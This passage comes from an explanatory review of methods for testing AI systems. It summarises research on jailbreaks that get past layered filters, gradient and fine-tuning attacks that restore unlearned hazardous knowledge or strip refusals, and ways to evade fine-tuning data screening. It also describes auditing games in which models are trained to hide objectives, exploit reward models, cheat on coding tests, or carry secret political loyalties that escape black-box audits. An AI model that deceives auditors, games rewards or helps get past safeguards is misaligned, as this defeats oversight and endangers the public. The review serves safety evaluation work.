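Giving the systems more time helped only a little. Yang and colleagues chose ten flaws that the six systems had missed, added two newer systems, and allowed 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. Eight of 160 scheduled attempts succeeded, five of them within the original limits. Model providers' safeguards blocked 21 attempts, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra. A tester who relies on a commercial model can therefore lose access to it if the provider mistakes the testing for an attack.

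Knowing which product they were testing may have helped the systems more than seeing its code. Yang and colleagues removed product names and other identifying details from the applications because the flaws were already public and the models might have memorised them. When they restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21 to 41 per cent. They chose these 20 to balance earlier successes and failures, so this gain is not directly comparable with the gain from source code across all 132. The names would be less useful for an unpublished flaw, although familiarity with the product's normal behaviour would still help.

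### Which part refused?

Casper and colleagues object to black-box access partly because testers cannot examine a system's parts separately. If the shop's agent refuses to write a fraudulent email, for example, the refusal could come from a filter on incoming messages, the model, or another filter on its replies.

A good input filter can hide how often the model behind it would answer harmful prompts. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a small language model with and without an external input filter called Jev. Of 720 prompts labelled harmful, the model answered 527 (73 per cent) when it ran alone and 17 (2.4 per cent) behind the filter. The filter blocked 698 prompts, 510 of which the model had answered when it ran alone. Anyone who tested only the complete system might think the model itself was cautious, and then switch to a cheaper filter that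 let many more harmful prompts reach it.

Separate testing also showed which part was refusing legitimate requests. On 250 safe prompts that contained alarming words, refusals rose from 3 to 27 when the researchers added the filter, which was responsible for 24 of them. Retraining the model to be less cautious would have done almost nothing to reduce these refusals. "Answered" here means only that the model did not refuse. Cognetti and Krishnamachari judged six answers to be safe in a sample of 40 answers to harmful prompts, so the 73 per cent figure somewhat overstates the danger.

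Testing only the model produces the opposite error. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied published jailbreaks to several models and checked whether various filters would have caught the prompt or the reply. Nearly every technique could be caught by at least one filter, so they suggest that earlier studies exaggerated how well these attacks work in practice. For example, the automated attack PAIR succeeded 94 per cent of the time against the open model Mistral-7B, but only between almost none and 53 per cent of its attempts got past the checks on both prompt and reply, depending on the filter.

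This is only modest reassurance, because a real product would not run every filter that Xin and colleagues tried. A filter can also catch every attack by blocking too many harmless messages. The attacks were designed to beat models, so their failure against filters is weak evidence of how an attacker who knows about the filter would do.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested that harder case by placing filters before and after an open model. An established attack failed on every request in a set of especially dangerous ones. They then developed attacks against each part in turn, using only the system's responses and knowledge of which part had blocked each attempt. The combined attack succeeded on 71 per cent of the requests. The first result had made the whole system look secure, but the early refusals had kept the later parts from being tested.

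The researchers also prepared an attack on a substitute system that they could inspect fully, then transferred it to the real one, where it succeeded on 33 per cent of the requests. This does not quite show what an attacker could do without knowing which part had blocked an attempt, because the researchers saved time by testing candidates on the target's individual parts and picking the best. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so the difference between 71 and 33 per cent does not cleanly measure the value of that knowledge.

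McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make all refusals look alike, whichever component they come from. This would slow attackers down by hiding which component blocked a request, but it would also hide that from outside testers. A developer can avoid the conflict by giving trusted testers details that it withholds from the public.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its system by American and British government bodies. The testers received several configurations, from an unprotected model to one with every safeguard running, and could see the scores that the filters gave to messages. They found that false annotations in the text could fool some filters, a flaw Anthropic then fixed. They also found a universal jailbreak that exposed a weakness so general that the company restructured its safeguards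 instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic says the deeper access made such discoveries possible, but it did not compare these testers with an equally skilled team that had only the finished product.

Developers do not always publish results for both the separate components and the complete system. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives its jailbreak figures for the "underlying model", which gave forbidden answers to about 1 per cent of requests in an internal set of fixed user jailbreaks. For the separate input filter, xAI states only that it refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The system card contains no figures on how often the filter would catch disguised requests, which most attackers would use.

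## What do gradients, internal edits and fine-tuning reveal that prompts do not?

A tester who can read the furniture shop's source code and switch off its filters can still examine the model only by sending it inputs. With the model's weights, the tester can also calculate which inputs to try, change the numbers inside the model while it runs, or retrain it. Any customer could send the calculated inputs. The other two methods alter the model, and because no customer will use the altered version, the tester needs more argument to show what the results reveal about the original.

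### How the three attacks work

A language model represents each token by a long list of numbers called an embedding. To run a gradient-guided search, the tester chooses something the model ought not to write, often just the opening words of a compliant reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to those words, so a lower loss means a likelier reply. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the prompt, replacing token a with token b changes the loss by roughly

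(e_b − e_a) · g,

where e_a and e_b are the two tokens' embeddings. The estimate holds only for tiny changes, and swapping one token for another is a large one, so it is often wrong. A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 100,000 allows two million single-token swaps. GCG, the gradient method described earlier, uses the estimate to shortlist perhaps 256 tokens for each position. It then runs the model on a sample of the resulting prompts, keeps the best and starts again.

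Attacks on activations avoid this difficulty because activations are continuous. The tester adds a list of numbers to the embeddings, or to the output of a later layer, and adjusts it by gradient descent, usually with a limit on its magnitude. Without a limit, a large enough change could make the model produce almost any output, whether or not it had the relevant knowledge. This attack needs software that can change activations while the model runs, and there may be no text that would produce the same activations.

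Fine-tuning changes the weights. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples and moves the weights θ a small distance η against it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical LoRA attack trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. De facto white-box access is enough for either method.

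### Knowledge that survived unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by training it further, which researchers call unlearning. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They measured the remaining knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

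They then attacked every model in 11 ways. The five input attacks were two gradient-guided searches, a search guided by token probabilities, a version of PAIR and one hand-written prompt. The six tampering attacks were perturbing the embeddings, perturbing a later layer, deleting the 15 per cent of weights that seemed least important, and three kinds of fine-tuning. Three of the input attacks also used information from inside the model, so comparing input attacks with tampering attacks is not the same as comparing black-box with white-box access.

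The table gives the best version from each method. The last column is a score for the quality of the model's conversation before any attack.

| Unlearning method | How it suppresses knowledge | Test accuracy before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RR | Redirects activations on hazardous topics | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
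| ELM | Trains the model to imitate ignorance | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| PB&J | Removes parts of the activations that matter most for the topic | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| RMU+LAT | Adds simulated activation attacks to RMU | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
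| GradDiff | Raises the model's error on hazardous text | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | Trains against a simulated fine-tuning attacker | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

RR, also known as circuit breaking, shows the difference most clearly. It cut accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, close to guessing, and the best input attack raised this only to 0.28. A tester limited to inputs would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised accuracy to 0.66, recovering about nine tenths of the loss. With ELM, the best input attack raised accuracy from 0.24 to 0.38, enough to suggest that some knowledge remained, and tampering raised it to 0.71, a full recovery.

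Che and colleagues also scored each method by subtracting the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge, then dividing by the largest possible loss of hazardous knowledge. RR lowered the model's result on the biology test by 0.44 and its general ability by only 0.01, for a score of 0.43/0.45, or 0.96. TAR resisted tampering much better than the others but scored only 0.09, because its training badly damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation.

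The input attacks could have been stronger. Each had to find one piece of text that worked for every question, and none involved a back-and-forth conversation with the model. A skilled person adapting to each reply might have recovered more than 0.02 from RR. However, the input attacks did not fail because they used too little computation. GCG ran the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times, while a typical fine-tuning attack needed at most a few dozen passes.

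Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for every method that had left the model usable. Che and colleagues say this took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples, so some recoveries may have taken longer. Even the shortest run, a single step on 64 passages, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

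### Did the training reveal the knowledge or teach it?

Fine-tuning teaches models things, so a high score afterwards might reflect new knowledge. If a tester trained the furniture shop's model on thousands of fraudulent emails and it then wrote convincing ones, nobody could tell whether it could already do so before the training.

The single-step run is unlikely to have taught the model enough hazardous biology to answer a broad test. The model processed only 64 passages, once each, from biology papers chosen to be non-hazardous. They contained at most 32,768 tokens, or very roughly 25,000 words. Tampering also raised the original model's accuracy by only 0.01, although an input attack raised it by 0.05. If the fine-tuning had taught much that was new, the original model should have learned it too.

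That check does not rule out re-teaching, in which a model relearns lost knowledge from the passages. Some of the longer runs used the hazardous papers themselves, so they are weaker evidence than the single step. Fine-tuning may also have restored the models' ability to take a test. GradDiff's model was barely fluent, so part of its rise from 0.25 to 0.67 could have come from answering coherently again. This is less plausible for RR, whose model scored 0.61 on a general multiple-choice test before any attack, compared with 0.64 for the original model.

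The speed of learning during fine-tuning can also help show whether a model already had the knowledge being tested. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to match medical terms with their code numbers. The model finished learning the pairs it already partly knew by the tenth pass through the data, but was still learning unfamiliar pairs through the twentieth. Fast learning therefore suggests prior knowledge, while success after a long run is weak evidence of it, since the model also learned many of the unfamiliar pairs. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions of teaching and elicitation, which could eventually replace such rules of thumb.

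A tester at the furniture shop could apply the same reasoning by fine-tuning the model on a few honest marketing emails and checking whether its fraudulent emails improved. Giving the same training to a similar model that never had the skill would provide a useful comparison. A later section covers how researchers use fine-tuning in a related way on models that deliberately underperform.

### Can a model resist tampering?

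Unlearning tries to remove knowledge, whereas most safety training teaches a model to refuse. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested whether refusals survive nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. A grader scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

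The study counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. Without this condition, the harshest fine-tuning cut the score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 59 to 18 per cent. An attacker would then have a model that agrees to every request but gives little useful help.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. The most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning on harmful examples with a jailbreak pattern. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, slightly above ordinary full fine-tuning at 0.82 and LoRA at 0.81. Perturbing the embeddings was less effective against the larger models in the set. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own product may accidentally damage the safety training. Greater size gave no protection against LoRA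 in a smaller follow-up, where the score reached 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Five of the 21 models came with published defences. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The published version of TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model's general knowledge score was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 without the defence. Some of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

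Some defences did better against a weakened attack, which ran for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2 per cent harmful. When its settings were tuned for the purpose, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, neither of the two defences tuned in this way brought any model's harmfulness below 0.82. Such defences might therefore help a company that fine-tunes models for customers and can limit the training and screen the data. They offer little to a company that publishes its weights, because it cannot control how long others train the model or what data they use.

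Developers of defences tend to report much better results than outsiders find. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues cite a review in which papers often claimed that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in other teams' tests the best defences resisted several hundred. Two papers from 2026 are also pessimistic. *A Few Steps Further* argues that defences erode as malicious training continues, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* argues that even simple attacks work against them. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up an approach like TAR's. To succeed where TAR failed, it would have to keep the model useful as well as make it hard to attack.

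TamperBench's results do not cover defences meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material instead of teaching it to refuse. If a model had never learned the material, an attacker would have to teach it, which should take more data and expertise than removing refusals.

### Why test a model in ways its users cannot attack it?

The furniture shop's customers can send text to its agent, but they cannot retrain it. A developer might reasonably object that a fine-tuned copy is a different model, and that almost any capable model will do harm if trained to. On this view, the recovery of RR's knowledge only shows what testers can do in a laboratory, and the figure that matters to the public is the 0.28 that the input attacks achieved.

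The objection fails for open-weight models because anyone can download and alter them. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta did not mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3, even though it was about to release the weights.

Customers can fine-tune a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. Providers screen customers' training data, but TamperBench's review of earlier work describes ways to evade the screening, such as mixing a small share of harmful examples into harmless ones or training in a behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

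Someone could also steal the weights. A tampering test shows how much harm a thief could do with them, but not how likely theft is. That depends on the company's security, so a developer with excellent security could reasonably treat theft as a weaker reason to run the test.

The remaining reply is the earlier analogy with building safety margins. It is imperfect because engineers apply more of the same kind of load, whereas retraining a model stresses it differently from prompting it. Che and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that the two kinds of stress are related.

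They measured how much each of the 11 attacks increased test accuracy on each of the 65 models. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that nearly reproduce all the results. Three such quantities accounted for 89 per cent of the variation, much more than if every attack had exploited an unrelated weakness. However, 64 of the models came from only eight training runs on the same original, so they were likely to resemble one another anyway. The analysis suggests that the attacks are connected, but it is weak evidence that the connection would hold for other models.

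On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five input attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied another input attack, which only the team members affiliated with the institute knew. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Input attacks can therefore recover more than fine-tuning, but they rarely did in these experiments.

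Fine-tuning gives an upper estimate of what input attacks can achieve, but often a very loose one. It brought RR to 0.66 and ELM to 0.71, which makes them look almost equally unsafe, while the best input attacks brought them to 0.28 and 0.38. A developer choosing between them for a closed product would learn more from the input attacks. Milder tampering may be more useful for such rankings. The models that recovered most after some of their weights were deleted, or after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, also tended to be the most vulnerable to input attacks, including the secret one. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst input attack modestly improved the forecast's correlation with actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83.

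There is less evidence on jailbreaks. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between fine-tuning and input-attack results. Tampering results correlated well with those of Cascade, a private attack that works over several turns of conversation. All the models in both experiments descend from one small model released in 2024.

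For a closed model, a successful tampering attack is a good reason to keep separate filters in place rather than rely on unlearning or refusal training alone. It does not reliably show how often a customer would get the same material by asking.

### Do gradients beat prompts for ordinary jailbreaks?

Testing for unlearned knowledge favours white-box methods, because training has hidden that knowledge. Access to the weights may matter less in an ordinary jailbreak, where the model could usually answer and the tester only has to get past a refusal.

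Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, compared 16 attacks that need only prompts with four that need a local copy of the model. Their term "white-box model" does not cover every open-weight model. It means one of five small open-weight models that they ran on their own machines. They classed DeepSeek-V3 as black-box because they reached it through an API, although its weights are public. A fair comparison has to use the same five models for both kinds of attack, and some of the results on those models were:

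| Attack | What it uses | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | The plain request | 36.0% |
| GPTFUZZER | Prompts, rewritten by another model | 84.6% |
| IFSJ | Prompts, guided by the target's token scores | 72.2% |
| AutoDAN | Evolutionary search on a local copy | 60.9% |
| COLD | Gradients | 27.8% |
| GCG | Gradients | 8.2% |

The best prompt attack beat every method that used the local copy, and both gradient methods did worse than asking directly. The text GCG added apparently ruined an answer more often than it elicited one. But GCG ran with a batch size of 1, far below the standard version's 512 candidates per step, which probably weakened it severely. The figures therefore show that a tester could jailbreak these small models very reliably without gradients, but not how well gradient methods would perform at full strength.

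The conclusion also depends on whether one compares average results or the best attacks. The four attacks that needed a local copy averaged 42 per cent and the 16 prompt attacks averaged 37 per cent, which favours the local copy. But a real attacker would choose the best method available, which was GPTFUZZER, a prompt attack.

The earlier survey by Xu and colleagues compared 13 attacks on ten models. One attack, LLM-Adaptive, uses scores from inside a model to optimise the attack text. It succeeded at least 91 per cent of the time on six models but at most 5 per cent on o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. It also used the most tokens, about 444,000 per goal. ReNeLLM, in which a language model disguises the request as a harmless task, used about 5,700 tokens and succeeded on 69 per cent of requests to o1-mini and 80 per cent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

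Xu and colleagues describe LLM-Adaptive in one place as white-box and gradient-based, and in another as black-box with a substitute model. One of its targets was GPT-3.5, whose weights have never been public, so the attack cannot have used that model's own gradients. The result is evidence that optimised text can fail on stronger models, but weaker evidence that attacks using those models' own gradients fail.

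Better algorithms may make gradient access more useful. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed, tested and revised white-box attacks without human help. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety model from OpenAI, their best attack succeeded on up to 80 per cent of new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while existing algorithms reached at most 50 per cent. Attacks that the agents had developed on unrelated models also worked in a prompt-injection test against Meta-SecAlign-70B. Nasr and colleagues' text-only search had already beaten the Meta-SecAlign defence, so gradients may not have been necessary there. But in the GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B test, the new and existing algorithms had the same kind of access, which suggests that earlier comparisons partly measured how poor the gradient methods were.

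## Does looking inside a model find hidden behaviours that questioning misses?

A tester using a jailbreak or a fine-tuning attack knows what they want from the model, such as an answer about hazardous biology. But someone checking the furniture shop's agent for hidden faults may not know what to look for. The agent might steer customers towards one manufacturer, or be slower to refund certain people, too rarely or too subtly for anyone to complain.

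Researchers compare methods for this kind of search in auditing games. One team plants a flaw in a model and usually trains the model to conceal it. Another team investigates without knowing what the flaw is. Because the flaw was planted, the researchers can score the investigators against a known answer, which they can't do for a flaw that arose by accident.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

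In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams audit the same language model. It had learned to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's replies during training. Reward models have biases. If one overrated replies that contained lists, for example, a model with this objective would add lists whether or not they helped the user. The audited model exploited dozens of such biases and concealed its reason for doing so.

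According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders (a tool for reading activations), prompt-based attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The game is evidence that deeper access helps, but it does not show which part of that access mattered, because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data. One team's failure is also weak evidence about what other black-box testers could do. Marks and colleagues themselves introduced user persona sampling, the black-box technique in which the model writes the user's next message, and later studies found it very effective on some models.

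People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers have mostly switched to AI investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### How the inspection tools work

A language model has dozens of layers, and a final matrix W turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens multiplies W by a middle layer's activations instead, usually after rescaling them, and shows the tokens with the highest scores. When a model is about to refuse to name a secret word, that word may still be near the top of the list at a layer halfway through the model.

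A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites h as a weighted sum of "features" from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the activations, and nearly all the weights a are zero at any one moment. People or language models label each feature from the text that activates it most strongly. One feature might respond to legal language and another to flattery. The labels are guesses, and some are vague.

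In steering, the tester changes the model's activations and observes the effect. For example, the tester can compute an honesty direction by subtracting the average activations on dishonest statements from the average on honest ones, then add that direction to h while the model replies.

The newest tools use language models to describe activations in words. An activation oracle takes activations as input and answers questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations without being asked a specific question. These descriptions are easy to read, but the tester has to trust a second model's account of the first.

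### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The researchers gave a small auditor model the output of one tool at a time and had it guess the secret.

Their Taboo models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Their gender models answered health and lifestyle questions as though the user were a woman, or in other versions a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. A third kind of model received an ordinary request and an extra instruction in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. It followed both but would not reveal the coded instruction. The auditor had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

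The models' replies to ordinary questions contained clues. In most settings, the auditor did better with white-box tools than by reading the exchange alone. As a check, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to the original models, which had no secret. This output did not help the auditor identify the word or the gender, so the useful signal must have come from the secret itself. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, probably because a few words could express each secret.

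When the auditor instead asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user persona sampling both succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the gender and coded-instruction tasks. White-box tools also beat the plain exchange on these two tasks, but by a smaller margin. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it.

On Taboo, every method did poorly with direct questions. The training had strongly suppressed the secret English word, and prefilling worked notably better when the tester asked for the word in another language. White-box tools therefore outperformed only passive reading. Cywiński and colleagues did not try prefilling on the ordinary questions, where the white-box tools had worked best.

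### Fifty-six models and one investigator

AuditBench, mentioned earlier for its black-box tools, is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattery, appear in many replies. Others appear only in particular contexts. One is inventing citations only when the topic is AI safety, and another is giving nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic.

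To plant each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The first had the model imitate conversations from which the confessions had been removed, and the second also penalised the original confessions. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training give 56 models.

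The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens in each investigation and then submitted ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
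| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion, with prompts it wrote itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Records of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the automated versions, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than chat. Prefilling a reply, for example, helped the investigator a great deal, but only when a program did it systematically.

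The 58 per cent is an average of two very different results. Automated text completion succeeded on 87 and 83 per cent of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. The overall average implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on the models that had learned from demonstrations. In text completion, the model continues a document, so the method suits models that learned their behaviour from documents. A tester would not know in advance how a model had learned its behaviour.

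The effect of white-box tools also depended on the training. The table gives the average change in success when the investigator had one of five such tools as well as chat.

| How the models learned the behaviour | How they learned not to confess | Change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | +0.9 points |
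| Demonstrations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

These averages somewhat understate the better tools because they include steering towards honesty, which made results worse almost everywhere. The other four tools averaged about 51 per cent on the easiest group, compared with 40 per cent for chat. That gain is useful, but the result is still far below the 87 per cent for automated text completion. Nothing worked well on the hardest group, where the best tool beat chat by only 2.1 points.

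White-box tools helped a great deal with certain behaviours. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the easiest version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the pattern appeared. Automated prefilling and text completion did slightly better, with 15 runs each. No white-box tool helped with the favouritism towards Anthropic staff. Automated user persona sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions, because the model kept generating users who worked for Anthropic.

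The scoring favours the investigator, which can succeed even if nine out of ten of its guesses are wrong. AuditBench also contains no clean models on which to count false alarms. In Liu and Yang's audits of stroke models, described earlier, an AI auditor listed a problem in most of the clean models it examined. A tester who gets ten plausible reports of problems with the shop's agent still has to find out which of them is true.

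### Evidence that the investigator failed to use

Some tools gave the investigator good evidence but did not improve its success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they looked through the runs for its causes.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it. When it could prefill a reply, it often chose an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

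Other tools distracted the investigator from better leads. With the Petri records available, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of the runs where it read the records, it used its questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. It became better at finding models that deferred to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at finding models with a hidden concern for animal welfare (37, down from 60). Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

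An investigator may see a clear clue and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The investigator also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described how another model grew more enthusiastic over a conversation, which the investigator mistook for flattery.

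The ranking in AuditBench therefore partly reflects how well each tool suited this investigator. The helper model tailored its prompts to the investigator's hints, while the tools that read activations relied on a fixed set of 50 general questions. If none of those questions triggered the planted behaviour, the activations might have shown little of it. But the makers of the white-box tools had put work into them, refining and filtering their output on a separate set of models.

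### Would a better investigator or better tools change the ranking?

A stronger investigator would probably make more of a vague clue from a sparse autoencoder, but it would also write better prompts, so it might improve black-box testing just as much. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models than Haiku, though on a different task. They collected odd behaviours that open models had shown without anyone planting them, and measured how often each occurred before and after a change to the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

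A predictor model then had to judge whether a given change would affect the behaviour. It could read the conversation and, in some runs, query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions. The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, but the overall result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 also searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools, but this did not help either.

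A weak investigator is therefore unlikely to fully explain the poor results of white-box tools. But this test involved explaining behaviour that somebody had already noticed, not discovering a hidden fault. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering, because a predictor that could steer the model might simply run the experiment it was supposed to predict.

The value of an inspection tool also depends on how much the tester can learn without it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put a limit on the gain. Let Y be the model's yes-or-no decision on a new case X, D the record of earlier questions and answers, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. Adding W can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

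√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures the information about the decision that W provides beyond what the tester already has. If W adds 0.02 nats, a unit of information, the gain cannot exceed 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already reveals its rule, the gain is zero.

One study trained 720 small models, each with a hidden rule for making a decision from ten facts, such as whether to buy a car. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When models explained their rule truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, methods that used gradients to estimate the influence of each fact raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and much of their output reflected which facts were in the question rather than which facts affected the answer,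 as the gradients did.

Fine-tuning has produced the best results so far. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained a single LoRA add-on that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time when the add-on was attached to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for automated text completion, so the adapter's lead over black-box testing may be only one percentage point.

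Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of Marks and colleagues' model. Across 100 general questions, the replica's answers revealed 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers revealed the objective behind the biases.

The adapter is best at reporting what has changed since the training copies branched off from the original model. For two behaviours added afterwards, it gave a correct report in 22 and 26 per cent of replies. When the same behaviours were already present in the original model, the rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent. The adapter would therefore be more useful for checking customers' fine-tuned versions of a company's model than for finding a fault in the company's own model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses a simpler method, training the suspect model itself to report its objectives. The tester needs permission to fine-tune the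 model, but not activations or training data.

### A loyalty that questioning did not reveal

In AuditBench, good questioning found more than inspection. But Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a flaw that questioning almost entirely failed to find. They trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model encouraged extreme action. Otherwise it behaved normally. They also trained the model to refuse in many near misses, such as the same situation with another politician.

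In new conversations that met the condition, the models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time. With a different politician, they showed it at most once in 100 conversations. Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and text completion, using ten hand-written prompts for each. They varied how much the tester knew.

| What the tester knew | Loyalty detected by fixed prompts |
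|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and when this loyalty becomes active | 0% |
| The same, and whom the model favours, but not when | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

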